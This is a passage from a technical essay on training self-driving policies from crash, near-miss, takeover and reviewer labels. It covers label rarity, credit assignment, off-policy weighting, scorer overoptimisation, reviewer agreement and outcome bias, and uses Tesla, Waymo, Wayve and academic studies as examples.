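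−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits.

A good-or-bad label carries an average of 1 bit of information when half the records are bad. When one in 1,000 is bad, the average falls to 0.011 bits, so it takes about 88 such labels to match one from an evenly balanced set. The single bad label carries about 10 bits, but the other 999 add very little because a good label was already expected. A demonstration can carry much more. Recording which of 16,384 candidate trajectories a driver took gives up to 14 bits, although predictable driving gives less. This is one reason to train on demonstrations first and use the labels later.

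Rare crashes also cause a problem for reinforcement learning. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) consider a manoeuvre such as overtaking, where an ordinary attempt earns a reward between −1 and 1 and a crash earns −r. If crashes have probability p, they lower the average reward by p × r. When that product is tiny, the system can raise its average by completing a few more overtakes, even if doing so causes an occasional crash. The penalty r must therefore be at least about 1/p to matter (the paper requires much more than 1/p). But the variance of the reward, which measures how widely it scatters around its average, is roughly p × r², or 1/p when r = 1/p.

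For a crash probability of one in a million, the numbers are:

- penalty for a crash: 1,000,000
- effect of crashes on the average reward: 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1
- variance: 0.000001 × 1,000,000² = 1,000,000
- standard deviation: 1,000

Without crashes the variance could not exceed 1. The average of n attempts has a standard error of 1,000 / √n, so estimating the crash effect to within 0.1 takes 100 million attempts, about 100 of which end in a crash. A sample of a few thousand attempts will almost always contain no crash, which makes a reckless policy look fine, but a single crash in the sample makes even a careful policy look terrible. Because training relies on these estimates, it mostly responds to noise.

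The same arithmetic applies to labels, since giving each bad mark a million times the weight of a good one is equivalent to setting the penalty at a million. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that any method for minimising this average needs at least about 1/p attempts, because the first crash takes that many attempts to appear on average. They conclude that safety shouldn't depend on the learned part at all. In their design, the network chooses goals, such as a target speed and which cars to give way to, and a hand-written planner turns them into a trajectory under hard constraints.

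The argument is sound for a system that learns about danger only from crashes. The replies to it change what the system learns from.

One option is to label near misses as well. Suppose that 60% of risky turns and 5% of safe ones force somebody to brake hard, and reviewers mark all of those bad. One round of filtering then cuts the share of risky turns from 50% to 30%, and six rounds bring it below 1%, compared with 92 rounds when reviewers mark only crashes bad. The first round reduces crashes sixteen times as much as it does with crash labels alone.

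Near-miss labels can stand in for crash labels only to the extent that near misses and crashes have the same causes. According to Russo, the gain from a substitute label depends on how sharply it separates the available actions and how well its ranking of them correlates with the true one. In the two-turn example, the correlation is perfect by construction. Driving quickly past a parked van that might hide a child would alarm nobody on most days, so near-miss labels would underrate the danger.

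Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, generalise the variance argument and derive a second reply from it. If the ordinary records contribute nothing on average to improving safety, they add only noise to the training signal, so training on the critical records alone has the same average effect with less variance. If one record in a million is critical, and individual records of both kinds affect the network about equally strongly, the variance falls by a factor of a million. But someone has to find the critical records. Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone are not enough, because the system also has to learn from near misses. Even a recording that ends in a crash may contain long stretches before anything went wrong.

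*Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) is an early version of this idea in driving. It updates the network only on the examples where its error is largest. The resulting policy handled rare events better but did somewhat worse in common ones. Concentrating on dangerous scenes can easily have that effect, since a policy trained on too many examples of vans failing to brake may wait at the junction for a very long time.

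Simulation can also produce dangerous situations on demand. In *ScenePilot* (2026), a program steers the surrounding traffic towards near misses for 400,000 simulated steps, and a network learns to predict the risk in each frame. The training signal combines collisions with a term that grows as the nearest hazard gets closer, so the network can also learn from frames without a crash. *RCG* (2025) bases its simulated adversaries on recordings of real accidents and reports that training against them raised driving success rates by 9.2% on average.

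These methods have considerably eased the problem that dangerous events are rare in training, but each adds information that a crash label lacks, such as a distance, a list of critical scenes or a simulated adversary. The developer also chooses how often danger occurs in the simulator, so a policy's crash rate there is a poor guide to its crash rate on the road.

### One mark for six hundred plans

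A system that plans ten times a second makes 600 plans in a 60-second clip. Suppose a reviewer marks the clip bad because the car pulled out in front of a van, a decision that took one second. Only ten of the plans were at fault, but the label doesn't identify them, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem. If a training method lowers the probability of every plan in the clip equally, 98% of the correction falls on faultless driving. These mistaken corrections cancel out only if the same ordinary driving also appears in many clips marked good.

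A good-or-bad label teaches less about each decision when the record is longer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues examine a stretch of road where traffic from both sides has to cross over. Their car starts preparing 300 metres before a 100-metre merging zone and travels at 16 metres per second, so each attempt involves about 250 decisions. They reduce this number by arranging the decisions in a hierarchy. The car chooses whether to change lane perhaps once a second, and the lower-level choices can earn rewards over episodes of two or three seconds, or 20 to 30 decisions. This makes learning easier because people have already worked out how to divide the manoeuvre into parts.

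Takeovers also narrow the search for the error. The six-second window that Ren and colleagues label as negative contains 60 plans, a tenth of the number in a one-minute clip. But the window is a guess about when the trouble began, and it misses an error such as choosing the wrong lane twenty seconds earlier.

Value learning can in principle find the fault without such help, if other records share some of the same steps. It can then also combine the good parts of different records, which filtering can't. Suppose one record contains a smooth approach and a dangerous turn, and another a clumsy approach and a safe turn. The smooth approach and the safe turn would together make an excellent drive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that methods like the Bellman update can combine fragments in this way, while copying records with high returns may fail if no record contains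 the whole combined path.

Recent driving research largely avoids long clips. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains a scorer on four-second trajectories, each marked separately for collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort, direction and progress. A low mark for time to collision narrows the fault down much more than a single mark for a minute of driving. The marks come from a program that simulates each trajectory, and people would need far more work to provide them.

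### Outcomes that no log contains

Even if every mark is correct, a log shows only how the driver's own choice turned out. The standard way to judge a different policy from old records is importance weighting. It multiplies the mark on each record by

weight = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

and takes the average. Actions that the new policy would choose more often than the old one count for more.

In a log of 1,000 records from a junction, drivers might wait 990 times and pull out 10 times. To evaluate a policy that does each half the time, we weight every wait by about 0.5 and every pull-out by 50. The 10 pull-outs then carry half the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 records are about as informative as 40 records from the new policy. If nobody had pulled out, calculating the weight for a pull-out would mean dividing by zero, and we could not tell from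 the log how the new policy would fare.

For a series of decisions, the weights multiply. If a new policy is 10% more likely than the drivers were to take each of the 250 actions in a recorded merge, that record gets a weight of 1.1²⁵⁰, or about 22 billion, so a few records outweigh all the others.

Filtered imitation needs no such weights because, as Russo notes, the old successes define the behaviour for the new policy to copy. But this keeps the new policy very close to the old one. In the Bayes formula, an action's probability can grow by at most a factor of 1 / P(good) per round. In the two-turn example, 97.45% of the records are good, so the probability of an action that drivers took 1% of the time could rise to at most 1.026%, even if the action never failed.

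Since 2025, several groups have dealt with the gap by calculating outcomes for actions that nobody took. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed set of 16,384 trajectories, and a program scores each one in every recorded scene. The policy learns from all the scores, with no human trajectory as its target. On a benchmark of rare and dangerous scenes, it beat a strong earlier scorer by 2.8 to 3.8 points, depending on the image network. Despite the title, the method still depends on human driving, because the 16,384 trajectories came from clustering recorded drives.

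Rao and colleagues instead bend the path the human driver took and simulate the results. In 95,998 scenes they found 2.61 million alternatives good enough to serve as examples, or about 27 per scene, compared with one per scene in the log. They also keep failed trajectories so that the scorer trains on plenty of bad outcomes.

Their simulations run against recorded traffic, which doesn't react to changes in what the car does. In the record of the bad left turn, the van brakes hard because the car pulled out. If a program replays that scene with the car waiting at the line, the recorded van still brakes for no reason, which may make it look as if the driver had time to turn. Scores from these simulations are reasonable for small changes of path but doubtful where the outcome depends on how someone else would have responded.

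### Small errors and false causes

A policy that copies good driving almost perfectly can still drive badly. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in the situations that its training records cover. The first mistake may put the car slightly too far to one side, where the records contain little or nothing, and from there it may go on making mistakes. In the worst case every remaining step is wrong. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that over T steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step,

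expected cost of the learned policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + T² × ε.

One factor of T arises because the first mistake can come at any step, and the other because its effects can last until the end. With ε at one in 10,000 and T at 250, isolated mistakes would add a penalty of 0.025, but the worst-case bound is 6.25. Cars that recover well do much better than this bound. NVIDIA added its off-centre training images to teach recovery.

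The original recordings don't contain the unfamiliar situations, so labelling them doesn't solve the problem. The usual solution is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in which the learning policy drives and an expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into. Under favourable conditions, the added error then grows in proportion to T instead of T². DAgger needs the expert's actions, so good-or-bad labels aren't enough for it.

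*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) uses a program as the expert. As in *OPTED*, a teacher policy first learns without images. A camera-based student then drives every vehicle in a simulated scene, and the teacher provides a trajectory for each situation the student creates. After being adapted to real images, the student averaged 38.5 on HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that creates realistic images from recorded drives. The same planner scored 35.7 when trained on human trajectories.

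The gain came almost entirely from the medium-difficulty scenes, where the student scored 51.9 against 34.6. In the extreme scenes, which contain aggressive vehicles, it did much worse than the planner trained on human driving, scoring 21.6 against 32.5. Practice in simulation has reduced the problem of unfamiliar situations, but it has not made human driving data redundant.

Copying can also go wrong in another way, even with plentiful records. In 2019 Pim de Haan and colleagues described a problem they called causal confusion, using the example of a network that learns when to brake from images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The rule "brake when the light is on" therefore fits the recordings almost perfectly, but it is useless on the road, where the light comes on only after the car has braked. Covering the dashboard would make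 the network drive better, although it would have less information.

Outcome labels have an advantage over demonstrations here. The brake-light rule and the correct rule both predict what the driver did, so a demonstration can't distinguish them. If a car following the brake-light rule drives towards a pedestrian without slowing, the bad label is evidence against the rule. De Haan and colleagues used much the same principle in their remedy, which tries policies that rely on different inputs and either compares their rewards or consults an expert. Getting this evidence requires new driving, in simulation or under supervision, because the old recordings contain no such failure.

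A scorer can also learn to reward a habit that merely coincides with good driving. Drivers patient enough to wait for the van may also tend to stop well behind the line. If most of the good records share both habits, a scorer may learn to reward the stopping position and give little weight to whether the driver waited.

### Training against an imperfect scorer

Such an error does little harm while the scorer only rates ordinary human driving, where the two habits go together. It becomes dangerous when a policy is trained to raise its score. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, including overrated behaviour such as stopping well back and then pulling out in front of the van. This can happen without the policy deliberately detecting the error.

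The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose every trajectory in a scene is equally good, and the scorer's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 32 trajectories will then be overrated by about 2.1 on average, and the highest of 16,384 by about 4. Real errors are correlated between similar trajectories, which shrinks the effect, but a wider search still tends to find larger errors.

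Reweighting by e^(score / β) has a similar weakness. If a trajectory's score is 2 too high, its probability relative to the others rises by a factor of 7.4 when β is 1, and by a factor of 55 when β is 0.5. Raising β reduces the effect of such errors, but it also reduces any real improvement from the reweighting.

Rao and colleagues note that a high total score doesn't guarantee that a car could follow the trajectory, so they also require each example to pass checks on tracking error and continuity of motion. When their model refines a trajectory, they simulate the refined version and train the scorer on the new result, because refinement may have changed its quality. They also keep training the scorer on old failures as the planner improves. These steps keep the scorer learning from the kind of trajectories the current planner produces, where its errors matter most. With human labels, this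 would require people to keep labelling new batches throughout training.

Replacing the trained scorer with fixed rules removes the scorer's estimation errors, but the score still misses whatever the rules omit. To address the suspicion that their policy merely exploits the scoring program, Li and colleagues cite the policy's leading result on HUGSIM, where its actions change what it sees next. This is good evidence that the policy's skill carries over to closed-loop driving, but weaker evidence about the rules, because the HUGSIM score combines route completion with four measures also used in the training score: collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision and comfort. Neither score penalises making an oncoming van brake hard, as long as the car keeps enough distance by those measures.

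## Where do the labels come from, and how reliable are they?

The examples so far mostly treat the labels as correct. Developers can get labels from crash and near-miss records, takeovers, paid reviewers, programs that check simulated driving against rules, and AI models. What counts as bad depends on the source. The table shows the label each source would probably produce for the invented left turn, in which the car pulled out and an oncoming van braked hard.

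| Source | What counts as bad | Likely mark for the left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Crash record | Contact with something | Good |
| Near-miss record | A measurement beyond a set limit, such as hard braking | Good, if the record covers only the car's own braking |
| Takeover | A human driver took control | Good, because nobody intervened |
| Paid reviewer | Whatever the instructions and the reviewer's judgement rule out | Probably bad |
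| Rule-based check in simulation | A broken rule on collisions, lanes, progress or comfort | Good, if the gap to the van stayed above the limit |
| AI rater | Whatever the model's training and prompt lead it to reject | Depends on the prompt |

### Crashes and near misses

A crash is the easiest bad outcome to recognise, but a developer still has to decide whether the learned policy was responsible. If a driver takes over and the car crashes ten seconds later, US federal rules require the manufacturer to report the crash, because they cover the 30 seconds after a driver-assistance system switches off. Tesla's own tally would exclude that crash because it covers only the first five seconds, Reuters reported in May 2026.

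Near misses are more common than crashes, but researchers have to decide what counts as one. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. To find dangerous cases, they set limits on nine measurements. One is time to collision, the time until the car would hit the vehicle ahead if both kept their current speeds. It fell below two seconds after 142 of the 3,662 takeovers with usable data. Of 5,781 takeovers, 85 exceeded the limit on hard braking, and 253 of 4,014 exceeded the limit on straying from the centre of the lane.

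Four of the nine limits select the most extreme 2% of cases. That is a reasonable way to choose clips for review, which was Wang and Zhou's purpose, but it would be an odd way to label training data, because it would mark 2% of the driving as bad however carefully everyone drove.

The measurements can also be wrong. Among 749 safety-critical cases that reviewers watched, 323 showed the car closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those (30%), the vehicle ahead was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared in it late or didn't match the video. A program that labels near misses from such data would overlook some of them or record the wrong time for them. These cases may be especially important, since a system that hasn't detected a vehicle won't brake for it. However, Wang and Zhou can't tell from the recordings which component was at fault.

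### What a takeover shows

Collecting takeovers takes no extra work when a person is already supervising the car, but drivers take over for many reasons. Of Wang and Zhou's 16,446 clips, 60% show turns (4,192), lane changes (2,581), or stops at traffic lights, stop signs and the like (3,090). In most of these, the driver was probably carrying out a manoeuvre that the system couldn't perform, so the takeover isn't evidence that the system had been driving badly.

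The share should be smaller for a system that can turn and stop by itself, but the ambiguity remains. In the takeover-training experiment by Ren and colleagues, navigation accounted for 35.8% of the raw takeovers and lane changes for 33.5%. If the car takes a wrong exit and the driver takes over to correct the route, the six seconds before the takeover get a negative label even though the steering and braking were fine.

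When a driver reacts to danger, the worst moment often comes after the takeover. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Part of this delay occurs because brakes take time to reduce the difference in speed, so drivers did not necessarily wait too long.

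Takeovers are hard to label. A program that marks the most dangerous seconds as bad will often penalise the driver who was correcting the mistake. If it treats everything after the takeover as a demonstration, the policy may learn to copy the most dangerous seconds in the recording. The exact moment of the switch matters less. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off, but the median lead was only 0.08 seconds, which is less than the interval between two plans.

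The seconds before a takeover also have no correct action to copy, because the expert wasn't driving yet. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), which post-trains a driving model that also produces text, therefore gives those seconds generated language labels but no driving action.

How late a driver intervenes depends partly on instructions. Two former Tesla employees told Reuters they had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second after the system failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job* describes Project Rodeo, a test programme in which supervisors told drivers they had taken over too soon. John Bernal, a former test driver, said he was trained to wait until the wheels touched the white line before braking hard. A nervous customer might have intervened several seconds earlier, so the same driving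 could get a bad mark from one driver and none from another.

Needless takeovers are harder to count. Only about 4% of the takeovers with usable data came within two seconds of a collision. That doesn't make the other 96% needless, because the driver may have prevented the danger. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that they can't tell from their observations what would have happened if the system had stayed on. A developer could only estimate that by simulating the rest of the drive.

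When the driver misses an error, there is no takeover. Reviewers can't measure how often this happens from a collection of takeovers. They would have to watch long stretches of uninterrupted driving. If a program labels driving as good whenever there is no takeover, it also labels every missed error as good driving.

Takeovers are still far from random. Wang and Zhou compared 1,887 episodes in which a car was closing on the vehicle ahead, 308 of which led to a takeover within three seconds. A statistical model using speeds, distances and recent motion ranked a moment just before a takeover as riskier than another moment 76.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Traffic conditions explain much of when drivers take over, but a lot also depends on the driver's temperament and on things the model didn't include.

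### Tesla's labellers

Paid reviewers can look at driving that nobody interrupted. Tesla used them to choose which human driving its system should copy. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), quoted in Greenspun (2023), describes a planning network whose developers had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars by early 2023. The network became part of version 12 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, which moved away from a rules-based approach, according to Teslarati.

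Dhaval Shroff, who worked on the project, told Isaacson that Tesla used examples of human driving only when the driver had handled the situation well. Labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded videos of the driving. Elon Musk told them to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla trained the network on the videos that showed them.

This is filtered imitation, in which records are kept or discarded based on a reviewer's grade. It lets the system learn from better-than-average driving. But the comparison with an Uber driver judges driving by a passenger's standard, and a passenger can enjoy a quick left turn that frightens the driver of an oncoming van.

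Reuters, which interviewed nine former labellers and a former self-driving engineer, reports that hundreds of workers in a Utah office judge the driving of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system. They review video from cars using the system, mark examples of good and bad driving, and pass problems to engineers. Three former employees said the Utah staff doubled to about 300 in the six months before Tesla launched a robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025.

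Before a robotaxi demonstration at a film studio in October 2024, labellers also spent hundreds of hours annotating kerbs and road markings along the route. Such labels teach a network to recognise parts of a scene, not to judge whether a manoeuvre was acceptable.

A separate team in Palo Alto, California, which employees called the "trauma team", handled near misses with pedestrians. Its members had special permission to view the footage, although some clips reached other teams. Labellers saw only the clips their managers assigned, so many may have had little idea of the system's worst failures. Labels from different teams could therefore be hard to compare, since a reviewer who sees near misses all day may judge an abrupt lane change more leniently than one who sees mostly routine driving.

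Former labellers also described chronic turnover, which they attributed to monotonous work and generally low pay. Labelling examples as good or bad depends on a shared standard, which every new reviewer has to learn.

According to four former employees, managers often started projects in response to mistakes by the system that had appeared in news reports or on social media. One project, on sun glare, followed a video in which light reflecting off a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut the system down. Another followed news reports about cars failing to stop at railway crossings. By contrast, engineers treated speeding as a low priority, although it appeared regularly in the clips. Public attention can reveal a real fault, but it is a poor measure of how often the fault occurs or how much harm it does.

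The instructions given to labellers can also change what a mark means. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* summarises a Business Insider report based on interviews with 17 current and former Tesla employees. Tesla allegedly told labellers to ignore signs banning U-turns and right turns on red, so that the car would drive more like a human. If that is true, a labeller could correctly follow instructions and still mark a clip of an illegal turn as good.

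These accounts come mostly from former employees. Tesla didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions, and Reuters didn't see the videos. Several people independently described the same shifting priorities, so that claim is fairly credible. None of the accounts gives an error rate for the labels.

### How often reviewers agree

Wang and Zhou's team did measure agreement, though on a different question. Reviewers relabelled 325 takeover clips, without seeing the original labels, according to whether the driver was turning, changing lane, stopping or doing none of these. The new label matched the old one in 79.4% of the clips. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa takes into account:

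kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The reported kappa is 0.53, which implies that the reviewers would agree on about 56% of the clips by chance. Their actual agreement was therefore just over halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Judging whether a driver is turning is arguably easier than judging whether the driving is good.

If two reviewers independently mislabelled 12% of clips each, they would agree on whether a clip was good or bad about 79% of the time. That error rate is a serious problem when bad driving is rare. If 10 clips in 1,000 are bad, such a reviewer correctly marks about 9 of them bad but also marks about 119 good clips bad, so about 93% of the clips marked bad are actually good.

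Requiring three reviewers to agree on a bad mark cuts the false marks to about 2, but it also misses about 3 of the 10 bad clips. In practice, reviewers' errors probably cluster in borderline clips, where extra reviewers help less than this calculation suggests. But developers often select suspicious clips before people review them, which makes bad driving more common among the reviewed clips and bad marks more reliable.

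### Waymo's raters

Waymo filtered its driving data heavily before asking anyone to score a trajectory. In one case study, Xu and colleagues searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs. Their programs flagged 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, as unusual, and human reviewers kept about 30% of what the programs flagged. The resulting dataset contains 4,021 scenes in 11 categories, including construction zones, cyclists losing control and animals on the road.

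Raters scored three trajectories per scene from 0 to 10, using the deductions described in the first section. Waymo has released the scores for the 479 scenes in its validation set, a total of 1,437 rated trajectories. It withheld the test set scores and used them to judge a public competition.

Xu and colleagues don't report how often raters agreed. They support the scores indirectly, by showing that models with more relevant training and more camera views score higher. The average score was 7.14 for a baseline model and 7.39 for the most capable version. This is some evidence that the scores track driving quality on average, but individual ratings could still be quite unreliable.

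Song, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *DriveCritic* that the difference between a 7 and an 8 is unclear without a public scoring guide. The deductions Xu and colleagues describe only partly answer this objection, because a trajectory with one safety violation scores 8, and so does one that brakes needlessly and makes inefficient progress. Anyone who converts these scores into good and bad labels has to treat the two trajectories alike or go back to the raters' reasons.

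Waymo also applies the ratings to trajectories that nobody rated. A new trajectory gets the same score as a rated one if it stays close enough to it. For a car travelling at 11 metres per second or more, the limits after five seconds are 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres along the road. The score declines outside these limits, to a minimum of 4.

This lets a few ratings cover many plans, but 1.8 metres is roughly the width of a car, so a plan that leaves a cyclist plenty of room could get the same score as one that passes dangerously close. A sensible plan that differs from all three rated trajectories may get a 4, and so may a plan that drives into a wall. These errors matter more when a developer trains a policy to raise the score, as in Poutine.

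### Rules and AI models as raters

A program that checks simulated driving against fixed rules gives the same trajectory the same mark every time. That removes disagreement between reviewers but doesn't make the rules right. Song and colleagues tested a widely used set of rules called EPDMS, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, on the driving of trained human operators. Its formula is

score = (product of the safety marks) × (weighted average of the quality marks).

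The safety marks cover at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights. A zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. The quality marks cover time to collision, progress, lane keeping and comfort.

The operators averaged 0.92 on one set of scenes and 0.90 on another, but they should have scored close to 1 if the rules matched expert judgement. Their safety marks were nearly perfect, but they lost points on progress and lane keeping. The lane-keeping mark drops to zero when the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for more than two seconds, and about 13% of the human trajectories in the test scenes broke this rule. Some of those drivers had moved over to pass a stopped vehicle, which most people would call good driving.

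Song and colleagues then collected pairs in which the rules and human judgement were likely to conflict. Each pair contained the human driver's trajectory and an alternative from a fixed set. In 663 test pairs, one trajectory kept better to its lane while the other made more progress. The annotator chose the human trajectory in 608 of these, or 92%. In another 503 pairs, the human driver made less progress and the trajectories were otherwise equally good under the rules. The annotator chose the human trajectory in only 304 of these, or 60%.

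The paper's main author made all of these choices alone and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. The 60% is therefore the share of cases in which this one annotator thought the human driver's slower progress was justified, not a measure of disagreement between people. Someone else might judge the cases differently, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure agreement between raters.

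The rules matched the annotator's choice in 41.4% of the test pairs, less often than random guessing would. The pairs were meant to expose weaknesses in the rules, so this figure doesn't show how often the rules are wrong in general. In the progress-only pairs, for example, the rules always favour the trajectory that goes further, even when there is a good reason to go slowly.

AI models can take more of the scene into account. With a general prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the annotator on 55.2% of the test pairs. When Song and colleagues gave it instructions based on the annotator's guideline, it matched on 82% of the progress-only pairs. The two figures cover different sets of pairs, but they suggest that the model disagreed with the annotator mainly because the general prompt left out the standard to apply. People therefore still contribute judgement when an AI model does the rating, because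 they write its instructions.

Song and colleagues took this substitution further in the training data for their own rater. They used GPT-5 to label 1,938 progress-only pairs and simply marked the human trajectory as better in the other 2,626. A smaller model trained on these labels matched the annotator on 76.0% of the test pairs, up from 48.0% before training.

That improvement is real, but a rule of always choosing the human driver's trajectory would have matched the annotator on 912 of the 1,166 test pairs, or 78.2%. The model couldn't use this rule because the trajectories were in random order. Its choices also changed in 18% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order. More capable models have appeared since GPT-5, so AI raters may now do better, but a rater that agrees more closely with one annotator would also repeat more of that person's mistakes.

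### Marking outcomes or decisions

Human reviewers who watch a clip to the end may also let the outcome influence their judgement of the driving. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported experiments on what they called outcome bias. In one case, participants read about a physician who performed a heart operation with an 8% risk of death. Some read that the patient survived and others that the patient died. Participants judged the same decision more favourably when it turned out well, although they had all the relevant information that the physician had. When the researchers asked some of them whether the outcome should count, they said it shouldn't.

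Reviewers can make the same mistake with driving clips. If a child runs out from behind a parked van, a reviewer may decide that the car was going too fast, but approve the same speed in a clip where no child appears. Labels meant to judge the driving decision then depend partly on luck.

Waymo's procedure offers some protection against hindsight, because raters first identify the earliest moment when the critical event is visible. But they can also look ahead to see how each proposed trajectory would fit with what other road users did next. Xu and colleagues consider this crucial for an informed judgement. It helps raters spot collisions, but it also lets them penalise a trajectory for a danger nobody could have predicted. Takeovers have an advantage here, because the driver has to act before knowing how the situation would have ended.

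Developers could avoid outcome bias by stopping the clip when the car commits to a manoeuvre and asking reviewers to judge the decision. The potential gain is large. In the earlier example of two left turns with crash risks of 5% and 0.1%, one round of filtering on crash labels reduced the share of risky turns only from 50% to 48.7%. If reviewers instead reject 80% of the risky turns and 10% of the safe ones, one round reduces it to

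0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 18%.

Reviewers may be wrong about which turn is dangerous. Suppose the risky turns look confident and the safe ones look hesitant, so reviewers reject only 10% of the risky turns but 20% of the safe ones. The share of risky turns then rises from 50% to 53%, and further rounds with the same reviewers increase it again. More labels can't correct this error, because the reviewers consistently apply the wrong standard. Training on crash labels is much slower, but given enough comparable records it does favour the safer turn.

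It therefore seems best to train mainly on reviewers' judgements of decisions, made without seeing the outcome, and to use outcomes to check the reviewers. If the turns they approve lead to more crashes than the turns they reject, their standard needs to change. In the two-turn example, 80 attempts at each turn would usually reveal the mistake. Most real differences in crash risk are much smaller and would take far more driving to detect, so developers would have to rely partly on near misses.

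## What have driving systems trained on such signals achieved?

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes how a small electric car at Wayve learned to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road, with hardly any guidance except a safety driver's decisions to step in. Its network started with random weights, and nobody showed it how to steer. Later systems have used takeovers and other good-or-bad labels for much harder driving, but most started from a model that could already drive.

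### Fifteen minutes on a private road

The car was a Renault Twizy, a two-seater weighing 500 kg, with one camera on its roof. The policy received the camera image, the speed and the steering angle, and returned a new steering angle and a target speed. Lower-level software then controlled the throttle and brake to reach that speed.

Each training episode lasted until the safety driver took control or the car's speed passed 10 km/h. The driver then returned the car to the middle of the lane for the next episode. The reward at each moment was the car's forward speed, and rewards stopped when the episode ended, so the policy could increase its total reward mainly by driving further before the driver intervened. The algorithm was a form of value learning, in which one network estimated Q and another learned to choose the action with the highest estimate. Random noise in the steering and speed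 made the car try actions that the policy would not have chosen.

Kendall and colleagues compared two versions of a driving policy. In one, a second network compressed each image into a short code before the policy received it. After 11 training episodes, which covered 195.5 metres and took 15 minutes, this version drove the whole road without a takeover. The other version learned directly from the pixels and needed one takeover in its test after 35 episodes and 37 minutes of training. Driving straight ahead at a constant speed led to 11 takeovers, so the road required steering. These are the best results for each version, and the team tested the car on the same road where it had trained.

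Besides signalling when to stop, the safety driver used an "undo" command to delete any episode that had ended for a reason other than bad driving, often because somebody else wanted to use the road. Removing these misleading takeovers by hand is easy with 11 episodes but hard with thousands. The team had already tuned the learning procedure in a simulator with randomly generated country roads.

Training was quick partly because the car drove so badly at first. It covered about 18 metres per episode, so it got a bad mark every few seconds. Kendall and colleagues point out that takeovers become rarer as a policy improves, which weakens the training signal. NVIDIA's 2020 lane-keeping system averaged about 500 km between takeovers, so a car that drove that well would have to go about 28,000 times as far to get each bad mark.

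The reward also did not depend on where the car was supposed to go. A car rewarded for distance may learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, which cross the oncoming lane. The experiment does show that a car can learn a driving policy from scratch using takeovers, but the policy only had to follow one empty lane at jogging pace.

### Training on 11,162 takeovers

Ren and colleagues carried out the closest modern test, using a model that already ran on production vehicles and had learned from a large amount of expert driving. The model has about 140 million parameters and uses seven cameras and a laser scanner. Whenever a driver or safety tester takes over, the car saves data from the 30 seconds before the takeover and the 30 seconds after it. After removing damaged recordings, the team had 11,162 segments containing about four million frames.

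A program shifts the driver's correction to an earlier time to produce candidates for the scorer. If p(t) is the car's recorded position t seconds from now, measured from where it is now, then

shifted position at time t = p(t + Δ) − p(Δ).

Suppose the driver takes over and steers left two seconds after a given moment. With Δ = 1, the new trajectory starts with the movement recorded one second after that moment, so the steering begins after one second instead of two. Subtracting p(Δ) makes the trajectory start from the car's position at the given moment. The program makes five versions, with Δ from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds.

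The shifted path may not suit the earlier moment. For example, if the car was slowing down, a path taken from one second later starts at a lower speed than the car's current one. The program therefore rejects a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the current speed by more than 5 m/s or its heading differs by more than 30 degrees, and uses a random variation of the recorded path instead. Some shifted paths still leave the road. This happened in two of the four examples that Ren and colleagues illustrate, a right turn at night and a sharply curved ramp.

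The 134 candidates include the model's own 32 plans, three stretched copies of each, and the recorded trajectory, so the scorer has alternatives in such cases.

Moments in the six seconds before a takeover count as negative. For these moments, the candidate trajectory the scorer rates highest replaces the recorded one if its score is clearly higher. This happened for 34% of the negative moments in a sample of training batches.

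The team trained the driving model on the new targets, freezing everything except the parts that propose and select trajectories. For each scene, training finds the plan closest to the target among the 32, moves it closer, and makes the model more likely to select it. The driving model therefore still learns by imitation, and the negative marks affect only what it imitates.

### What the takeovers improved

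Ren and colleagues tested the resulting model in 596 scenes from takeovers held out from training. They rebuilt each scene with 4D Gaussian splatting, which represents it as many soft-edged blobs that can move over time. A simulator can then generate what the cameras and laser scanner would have recorded from places the real car never reached, which makes a closed-loop test possible. A run succeeds if the model produces valid trajectories and the car hits no road user, obstacle or kerb.

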